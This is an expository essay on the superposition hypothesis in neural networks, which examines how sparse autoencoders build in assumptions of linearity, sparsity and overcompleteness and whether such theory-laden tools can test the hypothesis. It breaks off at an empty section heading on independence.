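# Testing the superposition hypothesis with tools that assume it

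## What the superposition hypothesis says and how sparse autoencoders are used to study it

According to the superposition hypothesis, an artificial neural network uses overlapping directions to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The overlap does little damage because few of the properties are present at any one time. The hypothesis matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by analyzing its internals. A standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits the first network's internal state into many simpler pieces. People would like SAEs to provide evidence for the superposition hypothesis, but SAEs are designed around that same hypothesis, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

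### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. We can treat it as a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In Pythia-70M, a small public language model, the vector passed from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 512 entries.

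Researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for the entries of layers that apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in vision models do, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons in large language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

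Superposition is one explanation. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, trace the idea in modern deep learning to a 2018 paper by Arora and colleagues on word meanings, and the name to Olah and colleagues in 2020. It starts from the observation that meaning often behaves like a direction. Take the vectors that a language model assigns to words, subtract "man" from "king", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Generalised to any activation $x$ with $d$ entries, this gives

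$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j f_j .$$

Here a feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent internally, $f_j$ is the fixed direction for feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. Under superposition, $M$ is larger than $d$, and nearly all the $a_j$ are zero on any one input.

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than $d$ features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a bit of the others, which researchers call interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example. Two features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, so that $x = a_1 - a_2$. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (value 0). A positive $x$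 is read as the first feature and a negative $x$ as the second. This reading is wrong only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, it captures about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear reading never captures more than 50%, however rare the features are, so the scheme needs a nonlinear reading as well as sparse features.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. However, the largest overlap between any two directions can't fall below a limit called the Welch bound. For 5,120 directions in 512 dimensions, that limit is a cosine of about 0.04.

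Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron will respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition. Evidence for superposition therefore has to concern the feature directions, which nobody knows in advance in a trained network.

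### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that superposition can happen. They had no list of a real network's features, so they generated synthetic data in which each training example was a list of feature values $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. They set each value to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drew it uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list into fewer dimensions, $x = Wa$, and rebuilt it as $a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W$ are the directions $f_j$. Training minimised the squared error between $a$ and $a'$, weighting each feature's error by its importance $I_j$.

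A network with five features and two dimensions stored more features when they were zero more often. When the features were never zero, it stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Runs with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions showed the same pattern. A version without the ReLU stored no more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

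The loss explains the difference. For the version without the ReLU it is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert f_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(f_j\cdot f_i)^2 .$$

The first term falls when a feature gets a direction of full length. The second rises with every overlap, and without a nonlinearity this increase always cancels the gain from an extra feature. For an input with a single active feature of value 1, adding the ReLU changes the second term to $\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(f_j\cdot f_i + b_j)^2$. A negative overlap then adds nothing to the term, and a negative bias $b_j$ can cancel a small positive overlap. This is why opposite pairs appear first. Inputs with several active features cause more interference, but sparsity makes those inputs rare.

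Elhage and colleagues chose the sparsity and the number of features, which exceeded the number of dimensions. Through training, the model came to store the surplus features in overlapping directions instead of dropping them. The experimenters could inspect $W$ directly, so the demonstration needed no SAE and no circular reasoning. It supports the claim that training can produce superposition if a network has many useful and rarely active features. It does not establish whether a language model meets that condition, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

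### Five claims in one

Applied to a real network, the hypothesis bundles several claims, and a test can bear on one of them while leaving the rest alone.

| Component | Claim | How it could fail on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linearity | Features add up as directions, as in the sum above | The network stores some property along a curve, or in a way that changes with other properties |
| Sparsity | Few features are active on any one input | Most features have a nonzero value most of the time |
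| Overcompleteness | There are more features than dimensions | At most $d$ perpendicular directions are enough |
| Functional role | The network computes with the features | One can read a property off the activation, but nothing later in the network depends on it |
| Completeness | The features account for all or nearly all of the representation | A sizeable remainder has some other structure |

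An accurate readout of a concept from a language model does not establish that the model uses the concept. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights, which nobody trained to compute anything, already allows, for every pair of its sparse inputs, a linear readout of whether both are on. In the same 2024 paper, they say it seems to be an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

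Published definitions include different subsets of the five. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires linearity, sparsity and completeness: the activation must equal $Az$ for every input, where $A$ is a fixed matrix of directions and $z$ has no negative entries and at most $K$ nonzero ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) requires only approximate equality, which loosens completeness by an unstated amount. Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlapping directions and a decoder that recovers each feature to a stated accuracy, and they treat whether the network uses a feature as a separate question. Two papers can therefore both report evidence about superposition while using different definitions of it.

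A second distinction cuts across the five. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak form of the linearity claim, on which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, on which all or the vast majority are. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since any number of linear features leaves open what the remaining ones look like. The days of the week are a standard case. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list them among several reported counterexamples to the strong form, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B appear to arrange them in a circle. The weak form survives any number of such circles. (How badly they hurt the strong form is disputed.)

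The result of a test can also depend on what one counts as a feature. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that look for a single direction) distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" on the same boards reached 99%.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose activations have the form $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, where the directions $f_j$ and the strengths $a_j$ are both unknown. Recovering them from many samples of $x$ is called sparse dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field studied in the 1990s. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) approached this problem using a network with one hidden layer.

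Training starts from a large sample of activations from one place in the model; for one of their experiments they used about 7 million. The encoder turns each activation into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is larger than $d$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

Each entry $c_i$ is the activity of one hidden unit, called a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

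$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i v_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Each learned direction $v_i$ is called an atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. If the method works, each true direction $f_j$ has an atom close to it. Cunningham and colleagues left out the decoder bias. They also used one matrix for both encoding and decoding, because they reasoned that the direction used to detect a feature should be much the same as the one used to write it.

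Nothing so far makes the code sparse. The classic remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds the total activity of the latents to the loss:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |c_i| .$$

Training tends to leave a latent on only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Training could also lower the penalty by shrinking every $c_i$ and lengthening the atoms to compensate, so Cunningham and colleagues fix each atom at length one. The penalty still shrinks the latents that should be on. TopK autoencoders don't use the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest latents on each input and set the others to zero, so the experimenter chooses the sparsity directly. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and like the other rules it adds assumptions of its own.

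The experimenter also chooses $N$, the dictionary width. In their main comparison of interpretability, Cunningham and colleagues used twice as many atoms as dimensions. Later dictionaries grew to 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, although Shi and colleagues note that only about 12 million of the Sonnet latents ever became active. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warned that a dictionary with 30 million latents would not show that the model has 30 million features, because many latents probably overlap.

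### How researchers score the result

Two measures come straight from the training objective. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures, with 1 meaning a perfect copy. L0 is the number of latents active on one input, usually reported as an average. A stricter sparsity rule lowers L0 and normally lowers explained variance as well. High explained variance does not establish completeness, because the measure weights directions by how much they vary, and the model's output may depend on others. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to the neighbourhood of a single high-variance direction, yet scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

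The auto-interpretability score measures how well a description of a latent predicts its activity. A language model writes the description after seeing passages on which the latent is active, then uses it to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, their latents scored higher than individual coordinates, random directions, and directions from principal and independent component analysis, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer. Interpretability is also not one of the five component claims. As Smith points out, a network could use a direction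 to represent something like a program's loop counter, which would be a valid feature but make little sense to someone who looks only at the text that activates it.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled property, such as text being in French. The method fits a classifier that can use only a handful of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to neurons in 2023. With an SAE, the coordinates are latents, and high accuracy from a single latent suggests that the dictionary has isolated the property. The test covers only properties that someone thought to label, and it measures prediction, so it does not show whether the model uses those properties.

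For that, researchers edit the model while it runs. The simplest edit, ablation, removes one latent's contribution from the activation. When Cunningham and colleagues did this to a latent that responds to apostrophes, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, which is what one would expect. Activation patching goes further. They took sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and a variant with Vanessa in place of Bob. They then moved selected latents from their values $c_i$ on the first sentence to their values $\bar{c}_i$ on the second:

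$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in F} (\bar{c}_i - c_i)\,v_i .$$

The fewer latents the set $F$ needs before the model's predictions match those for the second sentence, the more precisely the dictionary has located the relevant information. Their sparse dictionaries needed fewer edits than principal components did. A dictionary trained with no sparsity penalty showed no such advantage, so sparsity mattered here. Of the usual measures, this one comes closest to measuring the functional role. But it covers only one narrow task, and it shows that editing along these atoms is effective, not that the model itself computes in terms of them.

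### The problem

An SAE's output always takes the form that the superposition hypothesis describes. The decoder writes every activation as a weighted sum of directions, the sparsity constraint keeps most of the weights at zero, and the experimenter chooses to have more directions than dimensions before training begins. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) labels the sum in the decoder equation "linear representation" and the condition that latents outnumber dimensions "superposition". The output would have these properties whatever the activations looked like. A good score may mean that the activations share them, or it may mean that a very large dictionary fits other kinds of structure fairly well. Most papers do not test which explanation is right. Of the papers classified in the 2026 survey of the linear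 representation hypothesis, more than thirty relied on that hypothesis to justify a method and two tested it statistically. In their review of related work, Hänni and colleagues (2024) wrote that dictionary learning had succeeded in finding interpretable features, but that it was unclear how much evidence this success provides for the superposition hypothesis.

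## What sparse dictionary learning builds into its results

Before training starts, an experimenter decides whether the codes can be negative and what form the encoder takes, in addition to choosing a linear decoder, the number of latents and the sparsity constraint.

| Decision | What follows, whatever the data |
| --- | --- |
| Linear decoder | Every reconstruction is a weighted sum of fixed directions |
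| Number of latents $N$ | The dictionary has $N$ atoms, more than $d$ if the experimenter wants more |
| Sparsity level ($k$, or the weight $\alpha$ of the penalty) | Few latents are active at once |
| Non-negative codes | The sum can add an atom but never subtract it |
| Form of the encoder | Each latent can respond only to regions of a certain shape |

An L1 penalty does not fix L0 directly, but the experimenter can raise $\alpha$ until L0 is low enough, so a low L0 is as much a setting as the number of latents. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, summarise earlier work as a sequence that starts by assuming linear representations, then applies sparse coding, then assesses interpretability. (They also offer theoretical grounds for the assumption, from theorems about networks trained to classify.)

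Non-negative codes alone can make a dictionary overcomplete. If an entry of the activation takes both signs, a single atom can't cover it because the atom's weight can't go below zero, but two atoms pointing in opposite directions can. With two atoms per axis, $2d$ latents rebuild any $d$-dimensional activations exactly, even pure noise, with at most half the latents active on any one input.

The choice of $k$ is hard to justify from outside the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers pick it with little justification, and they propose a rule that activates latents until the length of the code matches the length of the activation. The two lengths should roughly agree if the atoms are nearly perpendicular. Their guarantee is

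$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{1+\varepsilon(N-1)} \;\le\; \lVert c\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{1-\varepsilon(N-1)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest overlap between two atoms. The upper limit means something only if $\varepsilon(N-1)$ is below 1, and the Welch bound puts it at 1 or more for every dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. So the rule may work well in practice, but the guarantee has no upper limit in the case that matters here. The rule also takes linearity and near-perpendicular atoms as given, so a dictionary trained with it is no better placed to test them.

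Training leaves some results open. The reconstruction error at a given $N$ and L0 can turn out high. Which atoms appear, how often each latent is active, and how many latents are never active are also open. Most importantly, the atoms may or may not match something outside the fit, such as a feature the experimenter planted or a change in the model's behaviour. A claim about the network has to rest on outcomes like these.

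Even the dictionary and L0 together may not determine the code. Suppose the dictionary contains $v_1$, $v_2$ and (ignoring its length) $v_3 = v_2 - \tfrac12 v_1$. Then $v_1 + v_2 = \tfrac32 v_1 + v_3$. Both codes are exact and use two atoms, so the encoder's form and training determine which one the researcher sees. Theorems guarantee a unique sparse dictionary under suitable conditions, but those conditions can't be assumed to hold in a language model.

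### A dictionary of data points

Low reconstruction error at low L0 may be evidence that the activations are sparse sums, but the strength of that evidence depends on the dictionary's width. If a dictionary has one atom for every data point, and each latent is active only on its own point, reconstruction is perfect and L0 is 1, whatever the data look like. A commenter on Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024) raised this case as the limit of infinite width, and noted that such a dictionary discards all the structure in the data.

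Till replied that a one-layer encoder might not be able to give each data point its own latent, because a latent tuned to one point would also respond to its neighbours unless all the points had equal length. He is right about ReLU encoders. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a point only if that point is a corner of the data cloud. Points of equal length lie on a sphere, so every one of them is a corner. A TopK encoder with $k=1$ doesn't have this problem. If latent $i$ has the score $x_i\cdot x - \tfrac12\lVert x_i\rVert^2$, the highest score always belongs to the latent whose data point is nearest to $x$, so each data point activates only its own latent. The decoder can then return the point exactly if the atoms may have any length.

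No one trains a dictionary this wide on purpose, and it would reconstruct new activations poorly unless the training activations covered the space densely. Real dictionaries are narrower, but widening one can still lower the error at the same L0 by storing common patterns as single entries. The error is therefore weak evidence for the supposed structure unless someone compares it with the error that the same $N$ and L0 give on data without that structure.

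### Three atoms for two features

Sparsity can produce surplus atoms at very small widths too. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the network represents two features, one along each axis. The activation is $x = (x_1, x_2)$, where $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Each feature is present independently with probability $p$. There are as many dimensions as features and the feature directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition.

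The obvious dictionary has the two axes as atoms. Its latents are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its expected L0 is $2p$. Now add a third atom of length one along $(1,1)$, and use the latents

$$c_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad c_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad c_3=\sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

| Input | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
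| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | $\sqrt2$ | (1, 1) |

Exactly one latent is active unless both features are absent, so expected L0 is $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p-p^2$. Expected L1 is $2p(1-p)+\sqrt2\,p^2$, which is also below $2p$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, and the loss is lower with three atoms than with two for every $\alpha>0$.

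| $p$ | L0, two atoms | L0, three atoms | Saving in L0 | Saving in L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 5% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0199 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

At $p=0.5$, expected L1 falls from 1.00 to about 0.85. A researcher who saw only the dictionary would count three overlapping directions in two dimensions, the third at a cosine of 0.71 to each of the others. The latents would be easy to describe: the first feature alone, the second alone, and both together. Unlike these latents, no two of which are ever active at once, $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently, but neither L0 nor L1 measures independence.

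The saving in L0 is $p^2$, the probability that both features are present, so it shrinks quickly as features become rarer. This is somewhat reassuring, since the hypothesis concerns rare features. However, if two features tend to occur together, the saving is their rate of co-occurrence, which can be far higher than $p^2$. Even a small saving lowers the loss, although training may fail to find one of half a percent. If the dictionary has more latents than the network has features and the error is already zero, using the spare latents for combinations is one of the few ways left to lower the loss. With 10,000 independent features, each present 1% of the time, there are about 50 million pairs to choose from.

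If the dictionary is too narrow, combinations can displace real features. Till imagined three latents and three features, where the first two often occur together and the third is rare. Suppose all three are perpendicular and have strength 1, let $P_{12}$ be the probability that the first two occur together, and let $p_3$ be the probability of the third. Ignoring the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, it pays to drop the third feature and give its latent to the combination if

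$$p_3(1-\alpha) < (2-\sqrt2)\,\alpha\,P_{12}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $P_{12}=0.1$, this happens when the third feature appears in fewer than about 1 in 150 inputs.

The pressure towards combinations is quite general. *C²R* (2026) states a lemma that, for two latents at equal reconstruction, both the L1 penalty and TopK favour "absorption" over a clean split into perpendicular features. In absorption, a latent for one feature does not activate on inputs where another latent has taken over that feature's direction. This happens to $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the example above when both features are present.

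The encoder matters as well. The three-atom solution needs encoder directions that differ from the atoms, because $c_1$ has to respond negatively to $x_2$. If one matrix does both jobs, as in Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs, the latent for $x_1$ stays on when $x_2$ joins it, and nothing is saved. But tied weights don't rule out mixing under a hard limit on L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves, for two perpendicular features and a tied SAE with two latents of which at most one may be active, that the reconstruction error itself is lowest when the atoms mix the features. To see why, let the first atom tilt by an angle $\theta$ from the first feature towards the second. If $P_1$ is the probability that the first feature is present alone, the expected error is

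$$P_1\sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

Its minimum is at $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{12}/P_1$, so the tilt $\theta$ is zero only if the features never occur together. For independent features, the tilt is about 32 degrees at $p=0.5$, 6 degrees at $p=0.1$ and 0.6 degrees at $p=0.01$. The atoms tilt because the experimenter set L0 below the number of features that some inputs contain, even though no penalty is involved.

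### Combinations in trained dictionaries

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether training ends up at such solutions. They used two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and every input contained one feature from each set. A toy network of the 2022 kind compressed the four features into two dimensions, storing each set as a pair of opposite directions. SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the combinations. When the two features in an input had equal strength, only one of five training runs found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly.

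One reader objected that the SAE had in fact succeeded. It is trained only on the activations, not the original features, and the activations can be described using many other axes. When the active features have equal strengths, every activation lies on one of the two diagonals, so four diagonal atoms describe the data perfectly at L0 = 1. I think the objection is right for that dataset, which Anders and colleagues had themselves called contrived. It is weaker against a further run, in which 75% of the inputs contained only one feature and so lay on the original axes. SAEs recovered the original features more often in that run, but still not reliably.

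The same ambiguity affects an observation about language models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematics, while a dictionary with 16,384 had separate ones for complex analysis and for topology and abstract algebra. The researchers suggested that the model's true features might be even more finely divided. Till suggested that the model might have one feature for "the" and others for the subject, and that a wider dictionary has room for more combinations of them. Under both accounts, latents would become more specific as the dictionary grows, so observing this does not help to choose between them.

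More recent work treats the problem as established. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. It also cites evidence that many latents are approximately sparse mixtures of a smaller set of "meta-latents", as one would expect if many atoms were combinations. In a larger synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features.

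Till proposed testing whether the model's features really overlap as much as the atoms do by penalising overlap between atoms and measuring how much the reconstruction error grows. If they do, the error should grow a lot. A reader tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, at an L0 of 17 or 18. Another reader looked at an SAE for GPT-2 small and found its atoms more closely aligned with one another than random directions would be. Both results suggest that some of the overlap comes from the training objective, but they are quick checks posted in a comment thread. Anders and colleagues found that the penalty did not help in their toy model, where the unwanted diagonal atoms were already perpendicular or opposite.

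### What each encoder can isolate

So far the choice has been between dictionaries. The encoder imposes a further restriction, which Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out for the common types of SAE. They show that the encoder's nonlinear function, which acts on $v = W^\top x + b$, usually amounts to a projection, meaning that it moves $v$ to the nearest point of some set $S$:

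$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi\in S}\lVert \pi - v\rVert^2 .$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU is a shifted ReLU plus a shifted step function, and the step is a projection onto the corners of a cube. Training an SAE is then a two-level problem. The outer level is a search for atoms and codes with low error and high sparsity, as in ordinary dictionary learning, but it is restricted to codes that the inner projection can produce, which may exclude the best sparse code.

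The projection determines the shape of the region in which a latent can be active, which Hindupur and colleagues call the latent's receptive field. A "concept" here is a group of activations that belong together, such as those for nouns, not a feature that adds its own direction to a sum. A latent can be active on all of a concept and on nothing else only if a receptive field of the shape the projection allows can separate the concept from all other activations.

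| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts it can isolate | Adapts the number of active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all the rest | Yes |
| TopK | Wedges that meet at one point | Those that differ from the rest in angle | No |
| SpaDE | A patch around a chosen point | Those at a distance from the rest | Yes |

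Their alternative, SpaDE, gives each latent a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space. Its encoder computes the squared distances $\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2$ instead of the dot products other encoders use. It multiplies these distances by $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is learned, and projects the result onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to one. This projection, called sparsemax, sets the entries for distant prototypes to exactly zero, and the number of nonzero entries can vary between inputs. A penalty $\sum_i c_i\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2$ pulls active prototypes towards the data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws the same contrast more generally, between standard SAEs, which treat concepts as directions, and other methods, which treat them as points.

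The simplest experiment used six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin. The three far clusters form a triangle around the near ones, so any straight line with a near cluster on one side also has at least one far cluster on that side. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 latents each on this two-dimensional data. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every point of a cluster and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster, and SpaDE latents reached 1 on both.

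All four types ended with similar reconstruction errors, so the error alone would not have revealed the difference. In a companion article, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), the same team concludes that plots of error against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs. The article also claims that a latent will never activate for a concept outside its projection set. That claim is too strong, because the ReLU latents did activate on the near cluster, although they also activated on other clusters.

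A second experiment varied the dimension of the concepts, using five clusters in a 128-dimensional space that spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension; the 6-dimensional cluster needed $k=8$. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters, and with one choice of settings SpaDE matched the true dimensions almost exactly. Here the data did constrain the outcome, because even with 512 latents available, four times the number of dimensions, the points could not be described well with only a few.

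The other two experiments used trained networks. In one, the network was a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling English. The concepts were parts of speech, and the SAEs had 256 latents for 128 dimensions. SpaDE's best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had lower F1 scores, which peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech, and TopK SAEs needed a different $k$ for each. SpaDE did better even though the team had tuned the other SAEs on this task and reported their best results.

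For the other, they trained SAEs on activations of DINOv2, a vision model, for images from ten classes. SpaDE again had the highest scores, including a perfect 1 for classes such as French horns and gas pumps. However, the dictionaries were not overcomplete, because each SAE had 200 latents and activations in this version of DINOv2 have 768 entries. The result is therefore evidence about the shape of the concepts, not their number.

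These experiments are strong evidence that a concept can be present even when no latent represents it. They are weaker evidence about how networks represent things. Hindupur and colleagues studied concepts that exclude one another, whereas superposition is about features that can be present together and add up. They also scored latents against class labels and parts of speech, which suits a method that looks for clusters, but the scores don't show that the network itself uses those clusters. They compare their argument to a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that an autoencoder isn't guaranteed to recover the factors behind its data unless its design includes the right assumptions about how those factors produced the data.

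SpaDE also makes assumptions. Its designers say that it relies on concepts being far apart and that its latents can become too specialised. With a prototype on every data point and a large enough $\lambda$, it becomes the dictionary of data points and reconstructs points of any length perfectly with L0 = 1.

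## When a theory-laden measurement can test its own theory

Every type of SAE relies on assumptions about the structure it looks for, as do thermometers and telescopes. Philosophers of science call a measurement theory-laden if its design or interpretation relies on a theory. Since the 1950s they have argued about whether such a measurement can test the theory it relies on. In many of the cases they discuss, it can, because the result could still have counted against the theory.

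### Seeing with a theory

Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in 1958 that "there is more to seeing than meets the eyeball". Franklin's *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment* (2015) illustrates this with a photograph of particle tracks. A trained physicist sees a particle decaying into a proton and a pion, while an untrained observer sees an upside-down V with one leg longer than the other.

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend went further, arguing that even a thermometer reading depends on a theoretical concept of temperature, so observations can't confirm a theory independently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). Rival theories may also give the same word different meanings. Mass is constant for Newton but depends on velocity for Einstein, so it might seem that the two sides can't agree on what an experiment found.

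Franklin replies with an experiment defined by its procedure. Put a compressed spring between two balls, and pick a pair that fly apart at equal speeds. Then shoot one ball at the other and measure the angle between their paths after the collision. Newton's theory predicts 90 degrees and Einstein's predicts less. The two sides describe the balls differently, but they agree on what to do and how to read the angle. (Physicists have done this with protons, and the angle is below 90 degrees.)

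A measurement described in a theory's terms can still contradict that theory. The measurements of heat radiation that led Max Planck to introduce quantization were described in the language of classical physics, yet they contradicted its predictions. Kuhn's own account requires such cases, because in it anomalies drive scientific revolutions.

A more practical problem is that theory affects what people look for. In 1928, Cox and colleagues scattered electrons twice from heavy nuclei and found an unexpected left–right asymmetry. Neville Mott soon used Dirac's theory of the electron to predict a forward–backward asymmetry of about 10%. Experimenters spent the 1930s looking for Mott's asymmetry, and only a student of Cox's tried to reproduce the left–right one. In retrospect, Cox's result was evidence that nature distinguishes left from right, which physicists did not establish until 1957. SAEs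 carry a similar risk. If a network contains structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions, it may appear only as reconstruction error or as a puzzling set of latents.

The observer's perception is a smaller part of the problem. Brewer and Lambert conclude from cognitive psychology and the history of science that perception is strongly theory-laden only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or requires a difficult judgment. Guessing what a latent means from a page of example texts probably meets that condition. Reading an L0 value does not, and L0 is theory-laden because of how the instrument works.

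### The mercury thermometer

One way to avoid the problem is to use an instrument whose theory is distinct from the theory under test. Franklin attributes this idea to *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory* (Franklin, Anderson and colleagues, 1989). Using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand as their temperature rises is awkward because the thermometer itself works only if mercury expands.

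How much this matters depends on the object being heated. Suppose someone warms an iron rod until the thermometer's reading rises from 20 to 80 degrees. The rod could lengthen, stay the same length or shrink, and the thermometer doesn't rule out any of these. Water does shrink as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, and a mercury thermometer is good enough to show it. So an instrument that relies on one instance of a general claim (mercury expands when heated) can still refute the general claim (everything does).

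Now suppose the object is the mercury inside the thermometer. A higher reading is just a longer column of mercury, so no reading could show the mercury getting warmer without expanding. Relying on a theory makes a test circular only when, as here, the result could not have gone against the theory.

Clark Glymour built a general account of confirmation around a similar idea in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) and called it bootstrapping. A scientist may use a hypothesis to compute the quantities needed to test that same hypothesis, as long as other possible data would have led to a contradiction. Take the gas law $PV = kT$ for a fixed amount of gas, with $k$ unknown. One measurement of pressure, volume and temperature gives $k = P_1V_1/T_1$, and the law then fits perfectly whatever the numbers were. A second measurement can go wrong, because the law now requires

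$$\frac{P_2V_2}{T_2} = \frac{P_1V_1}{T_1}.$$

The second measurement still tests the law, even though the scientist used the law to compute $k$. David Christensen pointed out in 1983 that Glymour's original conditions also let data confirm hypotheses the data had no bearing on, so the possibility of failure is better treated as a necessary condition for a test than as a sufficient one.

An SAE's atoms are like $k$ because training computes them from the data on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Good reconstruction of the training activations is therefore like the first measurement. Reconstruction of new activations is more like the second, since it could be poor. However, it mainly tests whether the dictionary generalises, which a dictionary can do by capturing many kinds of stable structure.

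### Independence is a separate question

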